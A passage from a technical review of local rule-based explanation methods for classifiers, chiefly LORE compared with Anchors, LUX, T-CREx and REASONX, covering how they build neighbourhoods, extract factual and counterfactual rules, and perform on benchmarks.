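LORE creates the synthetic inputs with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly scores a population of candidates and recombines the best ones. It runs the algorithm twice, once to find inputs that f puts in the same class as x and once to find inputs that f puts in the other class. The two runs differ only in their score, called the fitness function:

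same(z) = I[f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]
other(z) = I[f(z) ≠ f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

Here I[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and d is a distance function with values between 0 and 1. The first term rewards the desired class, the second rewards closeness to x, and the third penalises exact copies of x.

An input z at distance 0.1 from x and in the same class scores 1.9 in the first search and 0.9 in the second. An input at distance 0.4 in the other class scores 0.6 in the first and 1.6 in the second, and x itself scores 1 and 0. In the second search, a distant input from the other class therefore scores higher than a close one from the class of x. Among inputs from the other class, the closest to x scores highest, so the search first crosses the boundary and then moves back towards x.

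The distance d combines one part for categorical features, such as job, and one for continuous features, such as age, each weighted by the number of features of that type. The categorical part is based on how many values match, and the continuous part is a normalised Euclidean distance. Guidotti and colleagues tried two other distances on one dataset and found no considerable difference in the results.

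With the settings they used, each search works as follows:

1. Start with 500 copies of x.
2. Select the inputs with the highest fitness.
3. Apply crossover, with probability 0.5. Two inputs swap their values for two randomly chosen features. For example, if (age 22, clerk, no car) and (age 30, no job, car) swap job and car, the results are (age 22, no job, car) and (age 30, clerk, no car).
4. Apply mutation, with probability 0.2. Random values, drawn according to how often they occur in the data, replace some of an input's values.
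5. Query f on the new population, compute the fitness, and return to step 2, for ten generations in total.

Every input starts as a copy of x, so crossover changes nothing in the first generation and all the initial variety comes from mutation. The two final populations together form the neighbourhood of 1,000 inputs. If the program queries f on every member of every generation, one explanation takes about 10,000 predictions. Unlike in Anchors, this number does not depend on how hard the prediction is to explain.

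Another difference from the perturbation distribution in Anchors is that the neighbourhood depends on f. It is built so that f assigns about half of its inputs to each class, even if f refuses 97% of real applicants. The empty rule therefore has a precision of about 0.5 on the neighbourhood, and percentages measured there do not carry over to the bank's applicants.

### Why a tree needs both classes

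To build a tree, an algorithm repeatedly splits the data on the condition that best separates the classes. A common measure of how mixed a set of inputs is, entropy, is

H = − Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the share of each class. The gain of a split is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the resulting parts, weighted by their size. A balanced neighbourhood has an entropy of 1, the maximum for two classes. If only 1% of the inputs belong to the other class, the entropy is 0.08, so even a perfect split gains very little. A tree with no splits would already agree with f on 99% of such inputs, and only ten of 1,000 would indicate where the other class begins.

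Inputs close to the boundary help because a tree places its threshold somewhere between inputs of different classes. If the nearest inputs on either side are aged 24 and 26, the threshold can be off by only about a year. Guidotti and colleagues show a two-feature example in which the genetic neighbourhood is denser around the boundary than one sampled uniformly at random.

However, the fitness functions draw only the inputs from the other class towards the boundary. Inputs in the class of x score best when they are near x, however far x is from the boundary. Suppose x is 22 and f changes its decision at 40. The first search then produces mostly ages around 22, and the second mostly ages just above 40. If no inputs fall in between, a split at 31 separates the classes as well as a split at 40. The rule "age at most 31" would be correct but narrower than necessary, and the rule for applicants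 over 31 would be wrong for everyone from 32 to 40.

### The path as a rule

In an example by Guidotti and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The tree tests age, job and income along this applicant's path, so the factual rule is "if age ≤ 25, job = clerk and income ≤ 900, then deny". The thresholds of 25 and 900 come from the tree, whereas Anchors would have been limited to bin edges fixed before the search.

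The path can contain conditions that the prediction does not need. In the loan model with eight possible applicants, the bank approves anyone who has high savings, or both high income and low debt. A tree fitted to all eight applicants splits on savings first, since the bank approves all four applicants with high savings and only one of the others. It then splits on income and debt. The applicant with high income, low debt and low savings therefore gets the rule:

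low savings, high income, low debt → approve

This tree agrees with f on every applicant, and the rule has no exceptions. But the rule covers one applicant in eight, while the best anchor, "high income, low debt", covers one in four. A reader could also mistake low savings for a reason for the approval, although they count against the applicant. A condition at the root of the tree appears on every path, even where it makes no difference.

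### Fidelity and hits

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three datasets: adult; compas, with over 10,000 defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending; and german, with 1,000 borrowers classed as good or bad creditors. They trained a random forest of 100 trees, a neural network and a support vector machine (SVM) on 80% of each dataset, and explained the predictions for the other 20%. Their two main measures were:

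- *fidelity*, the agreement between g and f on the neighbourhood, measured by F1;
- *hit*, which is 1 if g gives x the same class as f does, and 0 otherwise.

Averaged over datasets and black boxes, fidelity was 0.993 and the hit rate was 0.962. The fidelity figure is weak evidence because the researchers measured it on the inputs they had used to train the tree, and a tree with enough branches can fit almost any training labels. The hit rate is a fairer test because the search discourages copies of x, but it tests only one input per tree.

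The paper also compared the genetic search with simpler ways of building a neighbourhood, including these three:

| Neighbourhood | Hit rate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| genetic search (LORE) | 0.962 | 0.993 |
| the 100 test records closest to x | 0.924 | 0.855 |
| closest records plus random inputs | 0.946 | 0.904 |
| the same, with classes balanced by oversampling | 0.968 | 0.965 |

The fidelity scores are hard to compare because each tree was scored on its own neighbourhood. The hit rates all measure performance on the same task, and balanced random inputs did as well on it as the genetic search. Much of LORE's success in reproducing f(x) may therefore come from balancing the classes, which doesn't require a genetic algorithm. The genetic search had a clearer advantage for counterfactual rules.

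A local tree was also better than a single tree used for all predictions. On compas, the single tree had a depth of 12, while LORE's trees had an average depth of 4.7. Among the inputs that the factual rule covered, agreement with f was 0.937 for LORE and 0.857 for the single tree.

For LIME, a hit means that the fitted linear model gives x the right class. Guidotti and colleagues tried LIME with two to ten features and used its best result:

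| Black box | Dataset | LORE, hit rate | LIME, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| random forest | german | 0.925 | 0.880 |
| random forest | compas | 0.941 | 0.826 |
| random forest | adult | 0.901 | 0.824 |
| neural network | german | 0.980 | 1.00 |
| neural network | compas | 0.987 | 0.902 |
| neural network | adult | 0.918 | 0.998 |
| SVM | german | 1.00 | 0.966 |
| SVM | compas | 0.997 | 0.900 |
| SVM | adult | 0.985 | 0.987 |

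LORE scored higher in six of the nine combinations, including all those with the random forest, whose decision boundaries are made of the same kind of splits that g uses. Guidotti and colleagues conclude that LORE "definitely outperforms" LIME, noting that LORE's score is close to 1 even where LIME does better. This is generous for the neural network on adult, where LORE got 8.2% of the people wrong and LIME 0.2%.

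### A rule for the wrong class

When g predicts a different class from f for x, the rule explains a decision that f did not make. For the random forest on the adult dataset, this happened for about one person in ten. An anchor cannot fail in this way, because its class is f(x) by definition.

The loan model shows how a tree can have perfect fidelity on the neighbourhood and still misclassify x. The bank approves x despite low savings, but it refuses every other applicant with low savings and approves all those with high savings. If the genetic search removes all copies of x, the neighbourhood contains only these other applicants, and a single split on savings separates them without error. The tree then gives x the rule "if savings are low, then deny".

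This model exaggerates the problem because it has so few possible inputs. With continuous features, the neighbourhood would usually contain inputs nearly identical to x, and some copies of x may also survive the search. But a tree with a fidelity of 1 on the training inputs can still be wrong about x.

The user can detect a miss at once by comparing the rule's class with f(x). A rule that gives the right class for x but the wrong class for many similar inputs is harder to detect. Checking for this requires drawing new inputs that satisfy the rule from a stated D and querying f on them. Since the rule is fixed before the check, the simple calculation for a single rule applies. If f agrees with the rule on all 59 of 59 new inputs, the rule has a precision of at least 0.95 under D, with 95% confidence. Adding this check would give LORE the kind of evidence that Anchors provides.

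### Precision and coverage beside Anchors

Guidotti and colleagues call LORE parameter-free, in contrast to Anchors, whose users must choose τ. LORE does have settings, including neighbourhood size, number of generations and distance function, but users can leave them at their defaults. The drawback is that users cannot set a minimum precision and must accept whatever the tree achieves.

The rules can look quite different. For one person in the german data, the two methods gave:

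- LORE: credit amount > 836, housing = own, other debtors = none, credit history = critical account → 0
- Anchors: credit history = critical account, duration at most 18 months → 0

The two rules share only the condition on credit history. Both may still be accurate, since many different rules can be sufficient for the same prediction.

In the 2018 comparison, Anchors had a precision of at least 95% by construction, and LORE's average precision was very similar. LORE's coverage, the share of test records that satisfy the rule, was consistently better. However, the precision figures may not be comparable. The paper defines precision as the share of "the neighborhood set" that the rule classifies correctly, but it doesn't specify whether both methods were scored on the same neighbourhood. If LORE's rules were scored on LORE's own neighbourhoods, they had the advantage of being tested on their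 training data.

The 2021 benchmark by Bodria and colleagues, some of whom co-wrote the LORE paper, does not settle the question. It compares the two methods on fidelity, stability and running time, but reports precision and coverage for only two example anchors.

According to *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024), LORE's developers recommend a newer implementation that represents each category by a column of zeros and ones but treats these columns as ordinary numbers. A rule can therefore contain a threshold below 0 or above 1, which gives no information about the category. The 2018 experiments used a tree program that split categorical features directly, so results from the two versions may differ.

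### Merging several trees

Because the genetic search is random, running LORE twice on the same input can produce different trees and different rules. In *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2024) address this with an approach similar to bagging. They generate several neighbourhoods of x, fit a tree to each, and merge the trees into one, so the user still gets a single path as the factual rule. The new version also aims to make the counterfactual rules actionable, meaning that they suggest changes a person could make.

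Merging trees should reduce the effect of an unlucky sample, but it can't correct an error that all the neighbourhoods share. In the loan model, every search that removes the copies of x leads to the same split on savings, so the merged tree would also refuse x.

### Real records instead of synthetic ones

Crossover and mutation can combine values that never occur together in real people. This can produce what Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, call phantom branches, which contain only synthetic inputs. In their experiments, the share of phantom branches grew with the number of features. Phantom branches make the tree larger, and any counterfactual rule read from one may describe people who do not exist.

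EXPLAN (Rasouli and Yu, 2020) also fits a tree to generated data, but uses clustering to select representative inputs. Bobek and Nalepa object that EXPLAN still produces phantom branches, and that both EXPLAN and LORE include distant groups of inputs that are irrelevant to the decision for x.

LUX starts from real records. It selects records near x from each class, adds records around the boundary, and then adds any dense cluster that overlaps with this selection. It generates synthetic inputs only where classes are unbalanced or f is uncertain, and moves them toward where SHAP values suggest the boundary lies. To choose a split, LUX multiplies the usual gain by the feature's SHAP importance, which favors features that have more influence on f's predictions.

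LUX also allows splits on two features at once. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt, and both are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 100. The bank then approves half of all applicants. A rule that limits each feature separately and has no exceptions must have the form "income above t, debt at most t", or be narrower. Its coverage is

(1 − t/100) · (t/100)

which is at most 0.25, at t = 50. The rule "income > debt" covers all approved applicants with a single condition. Such conditions are harder to read when the numbers are less convenient. One rule from LUX requires x₂ < 1.00 · x₁ + 12.36, which Bobek and Nalepa admit is hardly possible to understand without context. They therefore display the splits as plots.

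They compared the four methods on 57 real datasets. The table gives average ranks, where 4 is the best and 1 the worst. Simplicity depends on the number of different features in the rule.

| Measure | LUX | EXPLAN | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fidelity | 3.40 | 2.47 | 2.54 | 1.58 |
| hit | 3.16 | 2.70 | 2.63 | 1.51 |
| simplicity | 3.53 | 2.10 | 1.57 | 2.84 |
| coverage | 2.93 | 1.25 | 2.89 | 2.93 |

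LUX was significantly better than the others in fidelity and simplicity, but not in hits or coverage. LORE's rules used the most features, as expected from a method that keeps every condition on the path. LORE and Anchors had nearly equal coverage, so the consistent advantage LORE had on three datasets in 2018 did not reappear on this larger collection.

Ranks can make small differences look large. On the bank-marketing data, for example, fidelity was 0.80 for LUX and 0.77 and 0.79 for the other two tree methods. Some of the underlying scores are also suspicious. On four datasets, EXPLAN and LORE both have a fidelity of exactly 0.80 with a standard deviation of zero, which is very unlikely in real measurements.

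Anchors ranked last in hits, which is odd because an anchor always names the class f(x). The low rank probably reflects how often Anchors returned no explanation rather than how accurate its rules were, since Bobek and Nalepa gave a method the minimum score whenever it returned none. On one credit dataset, Anchors had an average fidelity of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.48, which is close to what a mixture of perfect scores and zeros would give.

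Because LUX relies on real records, it needs a dataset similar to the one used to train f, which an outside auditor may not have. LORE needs only access to f and some knowledge of the range and distribution of each feature. If two columns nearly always agree in the records, as with mortgages and home insurance, LUX may also fail to identify which of them f uses. Each explanation also involves computing SHAP values, selecting neighbours and clustering the data, which Bobek and Nalepa describe as very demanding in time and memory for large datasets.

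## Counterfactual rules

A counterfactual rule describes inputs that differ from x in a few respects and belong to another class. For the 22-year-old without a job or a car who asked for 10,000, Guidotti and colleagues give two such rules:

- age > 25, amount ≤ 5,000 → grant
- job = clerk, car = yes → grant

Unlike an anchor, a counterfactual rule must be false of x, because it gives conditions that would change the prediction.

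### Reading an anchor backwards

Reversing one condition of an anchor does not always change the classifier's decision, because the conditions can be sufficient together without each being necessary. In the loan model with eight possible applicants, the bank approves anyone who has high savings, or both high income and low debt. For an applicant with low income, high debt and low savings, the rule "low income, low savings → refuse" is an anchor with a precision of 1. The bank would still refuse this applicant if only their income were higher, because their debt would still be high, though the applicant might conclude from the rule that a higher income would be enough.

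The counterfactual rules for this applicant are "high savings → approve", which requires changing one of the applicant's features, and "high income, low debt → approve", which requires changing two. Neither rule can be derived from the anchor alone.

A feature that an anchor omits can also affect whether the prediction changes. For the approved applicant with high income, low debt and low savings, the best anchor is "high income, low debt". One counterfactual rule for them is "low income, low savings → refuse". The rule has to include savings because the bank would still approve an applicant with low income but high savings.

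### One altered input or a whole range

A counterfactual example is a single altered input x′ that f puts in another class. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell introduced such examples to the field in 2017. As State and colleagues describe the method, it looks for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f returns a number, such as the probability of approval, y′ is the desired output, and d is a distance. The first term penalises a difference between f(x′) and y′, the second penalises large changes to the input, and λ sets the balance between them.

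A counterfactual example shows that one particular change alters the prediction, but not how far that change can vary. State and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict income from the Adult dataset and explained its prediction of a low income for a 61-year-old man. The closest counterfactual example changed only his capital gain, raising it to 5,095.51 dollars. Some larger gains, such as 6,000 dollars, do not satisfy the counterfactual rules, which require a gain above 5,095.5 and at most 5,316.5, or above 7,055.5.

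*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) makes the same distinction for court decisions. A contrastive rule states the boundary between two outcomes, which readers would otherwise have to infer from an example. A range is also more practical for people who cannot hit an exact value, such as an applicant whose pay varies from month to month.

### Collecting the opposite paths

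LORE gets its counterfactual rules from the same surrogate tree g as its factual rule. It takes three steps:

1. Collect every path in g that ends in a class other than g(x).
2. For each path, count the conditions that x violates.
3. Keep the paths with the lowest count, including ties.

In the worked tree of Guidotti and colleagues, x is a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, and g predicts "deny". Four paths end in "grant":

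| Path to "grant" | Conditions that x violates | Count |
|---|---|---|
| age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income > 900 | income | 1 |
| 17 < age ≤ 25, job = other | job | 1 |
| age > 25, income ≤ 1,500, job = other | age, job | 2 |
| age > 25, income > 1,500 | age, income | 2 |

LORE keeps the first two, so the clerk learns that either an income above 900 or a different job would change the outcome. The paper gives "deny" as the result of both rules, but this is evidently a mistake for "grant", since the algorithm collects only paths that lead to the other class.

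LORE also derives a counterfactual example from each rule by taking every value that violates the rule and moving it just past the nearest limit. The first rule gives a 22-year-old clerk with an income just above 900. The second gives a 22-year-old with another job and an unchanged income of 800.

Counting violations is simple but measures effort crudely. Earning 101 more counts as one change, as does switching profession, and so would reaching an income of 90,000. LORE keeps only the paths with the lowest count, so it can drop the option that suits a person best. For the loan applicant with low income, high debt and low savings, the tree from the previous section has one path to approval through high savings and another through high income and low debt. LORE would return only the first, even if the applicant had no prospect of saving.

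### How often the black box changes its decision

The extraction does not query f. If the clerk earns slightly more than 900, g will change its prediction, but f may still predict refusal.

Guidotti and colleagues measured how often this happens in their 2018 experiments. The counterfactual hit rate is the share of derived counterfactual examples on which f agrees with g. They also measured the fidelity of each kind of rule by F1, on the inputs that the rule covers. The table gives the averages for the same four neighbourhoods as in the previous section:

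| Neighbourhood | Fidelity, factual rule | Fidelity, counterfactual rules | Counterfactual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| genetic search (LORE) | 0.959 | 0.756 | 0.588 |
| the 100 test records closest to x | 0.894 | 0.583 | 0.349 |
| closest records plus random inputs | 0.920 | 0.712 | 0.494 |
| the same, with classes balanced by oversampling | 0.953 | 0.733 | 0.491 |

For about four in ten of LORE's counterfactual examples, f therefore did not give the predicted class. By comparison, g gave x itself the right class 96.2% of the time. The genetic search did better than the simpler methods, most clearly on the hit rate, so it is more useful for counterfactual rules than for factual ones. But an applicant who followed LORE's advice would have had only about a 60% chance of success.

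The low hit rate comes partly from where LORE places its examples. It puts them right at a split of the tree, and the split can miss the real limit of f when there is a gap in the synthetic inputs. If the split is at 900 and the real limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 850 to 950, an income just above 900 fails half the time. An income of 950 would be safer to suggest but harder to reach.

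The rules score higher than the examples, probably because most inputs that satisfy "income > 900" lie well above the limit. The quality of the rules varies widely from person to person. Their average fidelity is 0.756 with a standard deviation of 0.40, close to 0.43, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. Nearly all the individual scores must therefore be close to 0 or 1, which suggests that the rules work well for about three people in four and hardly at all for the rest.

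A program can check a counterfactual example with a single query to f. The first requirement for a counterfactual in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) is validity, which means that the classifier itself, not a copy of it, must assign x′ to the target class. If f still predicts refusal for the clerk at 901, LORE could try 925 and then 950. Checking a whole counterfactual rule takes a sample of queries, as it does for a factual rule.

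### Changes nobody can make

A valid counterfactual may be useless as advice. Guidotti and colleagues illustrate LORE with a defendant whom the black box rates as high risk. The factual rule is that the defendant is at most 39, African-American and a repeat offender. The counterfactual rules are "age > 40" and "race = Native-American". They acknowledge in a footnote that nobody can lower their age or change their race or gender, and suggest that knowledge about the features, which the 2018 algorithm does not use, could improve the way LORE counts changes.

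The rule about race may be the most important output to someone auditing the black box, because it indicates that the rating depends on race. The defendant can use it only to contest the decision. Removing such rules makes the advice more practical but can also hide evidence of discrimination.

*PAR* (2026), a paper on generating advice for people with an unfavourable prediction, separates four properties that a counterfactual should have besides validity:

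- *proximity*: x′ is close to x;
- *sparsity*: few features change;
- *actionability*: features that a person cannot change stay fixed, and others change only in possible directions;
- *plausibility*: x′ resembles real inputs of the desired class.

LORE's count of violated conditions measures sparsity, and its genetic search helps with proximity by favouring inputs close to x. Neither step enforces the last two properties, which differ from each other in the worked tree. A 22-year-old with an income above 1,500 might be rare but could exist, while a 30-year-old cannot become 22, however common 22-year-olds are.

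### Counterfactual metarules

*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, by Bewley, Amoukou and three colleagues at J.P. Morgan, deals with plausibility. Their method, T-CREx, fits one surrogate tree to a whole dataset of real records, labelled with the predictions of f, instead of fitting a new tree around each x. It treats every node of the surrogate tree as a candidate rule.

A candidate must pass two thresholds. At least a share τ of the records that satisfy it must get the desired class from f, and at least a share ρ of all records must satisfy it. Bewley and colleagues call these two shares accuracy and feasibility. They correspond to precision and coverage, measured on a dataset and for the class that the person wants. T-CREx then discards any rule that lies inside a larger one that also passes. For a given x, it chooses the remaining rule with the lowest cost:

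cost = number of features to change − share of records that satisfy the rule

A rule that requires one change and covers 5% of the records has a penalty of 0.95, while a rule that requires two changes and covers 60% has a penalty of 1.4. Rules with fewer changes always rank higher, and coverage breaks ties.

The same counterfactual rule is often the best one for many people, and a metarule describes such a group. In an example from the adult data, an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree works 35 hours a week, and f predicts a low income. According to the counterfactual rule, f would probably predict a high income if this person were married and had at least a bachelor's degree, provided that they were still aged between 40 and 51 and worked no more than 40 hours. If the same person were 55, they would fall under another metarule, whose counterfactual rule also requires at least 41 hours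 of work. T-CREx finds all the rules and metarules in advance, so explaining another prediction takes only a lookup.

The wording separates the features to change from those to keep. The distinction matters because a person who gets married and earns a degree but also changes their working hours may leave the region where the rule applies.

Bewley and colleagues compared T-CREx with LORE and two other rule-based methods, AReS and RF-OCSE, on nine two-class datasets. The black box was a set of 50 boosted trees, and ρ was 0.02. With τ at 0.99, T-CREx had the most accurate rules on eight of the nine datasets. With τ at 0.9, its rules covered the most records on all nine. At both settings, its rules were closer to x than those of LORE and AReS on seven datasets, although T-CREx does not minimise distance. Explaining every test record in every round of the experiment took four to five seconds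 in total.

T-CREx's lead in coverage is unsurprising, because it optimises partly for coverage on real records, while LORE looks for rules near one person. Bewley and colleagues also had to modify LORE before the comparison. They moved or ignored its thresholds for categories, picked one category at random when a rule required two at once, and kept only the simplest rule for each person. They excluded the rare cases in which LORE returned no rule. The results therefore apply to a modified LORE, and the random choices could have made some of its rules less accurate.

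T-CREx can also fail to find a rule. On three of the nine datasets, no candidate passed both thresholds in some settings. This happened more often when τ was higher. The user then has to lower a threshold.

A rule can be "feasible" under this method without being actionable, since many real people may satisfy a condition that the person receiving the explanation can never meet. In a test on diabetes predictions, the best rule for 12 people was "glucose at most 139.5, age at most 30.5 → no diabetes". Seven of the 12 were over 30, and six of those seven already had low enough glucose, so they failed only the age condition, which they could not change. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect they could add constraints without major changes to the method.

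### REASONX and the answer "no answer"

REASONX, a program by State and colleagues, lets users write such constraints themselves, as linear equations and inequalities that relate the original input to the counterfactual one. For example, "birthplace stays the same" is an equation, and "age may only increase" is an inequality. The program also turns each path of a decision tree into a list of inequalities. It combines the path that x follows, a path to the other class and the user's constraints, and checks whether any input can satisfy them all. It can then search for the closest such input.

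In the clerk's tree, the constraint "job stays the same" removes the two paths that require another job. The two remaining paths require an income above 900 at the present age or above 1,500 after 25. If income must also stay the same, none of the four paths is left. REASONX would then return "No answer", as it does in an example from State and colleagues where the user fixes one of two features. This is more useful to an applicant than a suggestion they can't follow, but it only means that the tree has no suitable path. The black box might still accept a change that the tree does not represent.

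REASONX also estimates how often a counterfactual rule matches the output of f. By default, it draws 10,000 inputs uniformly at random from the region that satisfies the rule, queries f on each, and reports the share that f assigns to the rule's class. For one rule about income, the result was 0.9982. LORE lacks this check, but because the sampling is uniform, the inputs may include combinations of values that rarely occur in real life. REASONX reports the estimate as not available unless every categorical feature has a fixed value and every continuous feature has a bounded range.

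State and colleagues compared REASONX with LORE only by listing what each can do. Unlike REASONX, LORE accepts no constraints from the user. With Anchors, they compared factual rules on 100 people from the adult data. REASONX took its rules from one surrogate tree for the whole dataset, which agreed with f on 92.1% of inputs at depth 3 and 94.8% at depth 5. The required precision was 0.95 for the results below:

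| Method | People who got a rule | Precision | Coverage | Average number of conditions | Seconds per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 100% | 0.930 | 0.174 | 2.66 | 0.303 |
| REASONX, depth 3 | 70% | 0.979 | 0.694 | 2.97 | 0.009 |
| REASONX, depth 5 | 76% | 0.988 | 0.602 | 4.00 | 0.010 |

When the required precision was also set to 0.80 and 0.90, REASONX had precision from 0.964 to 0.988 and coverage from 0.511 to 0.694, while Anchors had precision from 0.887 to 0.930 and coverage from 0.174 to 0.234. But REASONX gave no rule for 8% to 30% of the people, because it skips anyone for whom the tree's confidence is too low. These are probably the harder cases, and leaving them out raises its average precision and coverage. Its coverage increased as the required precision rose, which State and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of answers. The running times also exclude the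 preparation of the tree.

The evaluation compared REASONX's counterfactuals with those of DiCE, a method that generates several different counterfactual examples. Without constraints, REASONX's nearest example was on average 0.047 to 0.065 from x, compared with 0.821 to 1.036 for DiCE. REASONX found an answer for 96% of the people and DiCE for all of them. The comparison does not include how many of the examples changed f's prediction. The closest input that satisfies a path lies right at a split of the surrogate tree, where LORE's examples often failed.

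No check can guarantee in advance that a counterfactual rule will still hold once the person has acted on it. State and colleagues split the adult data in two and trained a tree on each half to simulate retraining a model on new data. For the 61-year-old man, the lowest capital gain that led to a high-income prediction rose from just over 5,095.5 dollars to just over 5,119 dollars. Someone who followed the first rule and reached 5,100 dollars would have missed the new threshold by less than 20 dollars. REASONX can search for rules that hold in both trees, but only after the second tree has been trained.

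## Whether the rules agree with one another

Anchors and LORE both use random samples, so a second run on the same input can return a different rule. Both rules can still be correct, because several rules can be sufficient for one prediction. Two rules contradict each other only if they predict different classes for the same input, since the classifier gives each input a single class.

### A second run on the same input

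Anchors estimates the precision of each candidate rule from a random sample of altered inputs, so a different sample may change which of two similar candidates it chooses. Ties are a further problem with text, because a review often has several anchors of the same length. Lopardo and colleagues report that the released program picks one of them at random when the classifier is confident. If there are four equally short anchors, two runs will then pick the same one only a quarter of the time.

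LORE varies because of its random genetic search, which is why its developers later merged several trees into one.

In 2018 Guidotti and colleagues ran both methods ten times on each input and compared the sets of features in the ten rules by Jaccard similarity. The averages for two of their three types of black box were:

| Black box | Dataset | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| neural network | german | 0.69 | 0.53 |
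| neural network | compas | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| neural network | adult | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| SVM | german | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| SVM | compas | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| SVM | adult | 0.87 | 0.67 |

LORE was more stable than Anchors in every row, though only slightly on compas. The gap was largest on the german data with an SVM, where a typical pair of anchors overlapped about as much as two rules that have two conditions each and share one feature.

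LORE's developers ran this test with a measure that favors LORE. It compares only which features appear, so "age at most 25" and "age at most 60" count as identical. LORE takes its thresholds from a newly fitted tree each time, so they can change between runs without lowering the score. Anchors uses fixed bin edges, so it has less of the variation that the measure misses.

A user can make either program return the same rule on every run by fixing the random seed. That rule is still one of several the program could have returned, and the user no longer sees the others.

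A different kind of stability concerns similar inputs. Bodria and colleagues measured how much an explanation e changes relative to the change in the input:

L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over inputs x′ near x

A lower value means more stability. On the german data, Anchors scored between 101 and 124 for three black boxes, while LORE scored between 622 and 757. On adult, the two were close for two black boxes, and LORE was less stable for the third. These averages come from only 30 records per dataset, and their size depends on how one turns a rule into numbers. But some of LORE's developers co-wrote the benchmark, and they had no reason to make LORE look worse. LORE may well use the same features each time it explains one person's record and still give a very different rule for someone with a similar record.

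Perfect stability of this second kind would be undesirable. If x and x′ lie on opposite sides of f's decision boundary, a faithful method has to give them different rules.

### Several correct rules for one prediction

Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least three of six criteria, and D decides each criterion by a fair coin flip. An applicant meets all six. Any rule that lists three of the criteria has a precision of 1. A rule that lists only two has a precision of 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375, just below τ = 0.95, because the bank refuses applicants who fail all of the other four. The shortest anchors are therefore the 20 sets of three criteria. They all have the same length, precision and coverage, so the definition of an anchor gives no reason to prefer any of them.

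If a program picks one of the 20 at random on each run, the average Jaccard similarity between two runs is 0.365. This is close to the 0.32 for Anchors in the table, although every rule in the example is exactly right. Guidotti and colleagues' test can therefore give a low score even when all ten rules are correct, and it can't distinguish this case from one in which the search makes mistakes.

Each of the 20 rules covers 12.5% of applicants, while the bank approves 65.6%. An applicant with all six advantages could lose any three and still get the loan, but if she sees only the rule "steady job, no debts, owns a home", she may think the loan depends on her job. She could work out that it doesn't if she saw all 20 rules, since a change can reverse the decision only if none of the rules applies to her any more.

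Which rule Anchors shows can also affect whether an auditor detects discrimination. A classifier might refuse everyone with a low income and everyone from one ethnic minority. If 30% of applicants have a low income and 5% belong to the minority, an applicant with both characteristics has two anchors with one condition each. Anchors returns the one about income because it has the larger coverage. An auditor would have to look at minority applicants with higher incomes to find the other rule. Choosing by coverage makes rules about small groups less likely to be shown whenever a broader rule also holds.

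Rules from different methods can differ just as much. For the 35-year-old professional in Bodria and colleagues' benchmark, Anchors and LORE each returned a five-condition rule that predicted a high income, but education was the only feature the two rules shared.

### When two rules contradict each other

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that two anchors with different predictions may apply to the same new input. They considered this unlikely because every anchor has high precision and because their procedure for selecting a set of anchors favours rules with little overlap.

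The argument from precision can be made exact. Let A and B be rules that predict different classes, both with precision of at least τ under the same distribution D. Since f gives each input one class, any input that satisfies both rules is an exception to at least one of them. The exceptions to A have a probability of at most (1 − τ) · cov(A), and the same holds for B. Therefore

P( A(z) = 1 and B(z) = 1 ) ≤ (1 − τ) · ( cov(A) + cov(B) )

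If τ = 0.95 and each rule has a coverage of 0.1, the overlap has a probability of at most 0.05 · 0.2 = 0.01, a tenth of each rule's coverage. At τ = 0.99, the limit falls to 0.002.

The bound is less reassuring if one rule is much wider than the other. A rule that covers 38% of inputs can be wrong on 1.9% of all inputs. An opposing rule that covers 2% needs to be right on only 1.9%, so it can lie entirely inside the wider one. For example, a broad rule might predict a low income for people without a degree, and a narrow rule might predict a high income for the few of them with large capital gains. Both would be proper anchors. For someone covered by both, a reader should follow the narrow rule, which is right 95% of the time in the overlap, compared with 5% for the broad rule.

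Conflicts also become more common once everyone receives a rule. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) explains a low-income prediction for a 38-year-old farm worker in the adult data. With τ at 0.95, Anchors returned a rule with three conditions, which 1,690 records in the test set satisfied. The classifier predicted a low income for 1,655 of them and a high income for the other 35. An anchor always predicts the class f(x), so an anchor for any of these 35 people would predict a high income, and that person would then satisfy two rules with opposite predictions. Every exception to a rule produces such a conflict, so at τ = 0.95 it can affect up to one in twenty of the people a rule covers.

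Dasgupta and colleagues define two measures for such problems, both on the distribution of inputs that occur in practice:

- *sufficiency* is the probability that f gives the same class to x and to another input that satisfies the rule for x;
- *consistency* is the probability that f gives the same class to x and to another input for which the method returns the same rule.

A rule's sufficiency is its precision on real inputs, which was 0.98 in the farm worker's case. Consistency was 1, because Anchors returned this exact rule for only 53 of the 1,690 records and f predicted a low income for all 53. A method can therefore have perfect consistency even when its rules have exceptions.

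On film reviews, with a linear classifier, Anchors had an estimated sufficiency of 0.61 and a consistency of 0.54. Highlighting each review's first word gave 0.48 and 0.37. The estimator assigns a score of zero whenever it finds no second review to compare, and many anchors were too specific to recur, so a sufficiency of 0.61 doesn't mean that 39% of the matching reviews had the opposite label. Because of the same zero-scoring rule, highlighting every word scored zero on both measures, although its true score is 1.

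Dasgupta and colleagues did not measure sufficiency for LIME, because it is often unclear which other inputs a set of weights applies to. Two LIME charts can therefore give the word "not" opposite signs without clearly conflicting. An advantage of rules is that readers can see when two of them contradict each other.

### Rules tested on different inputs

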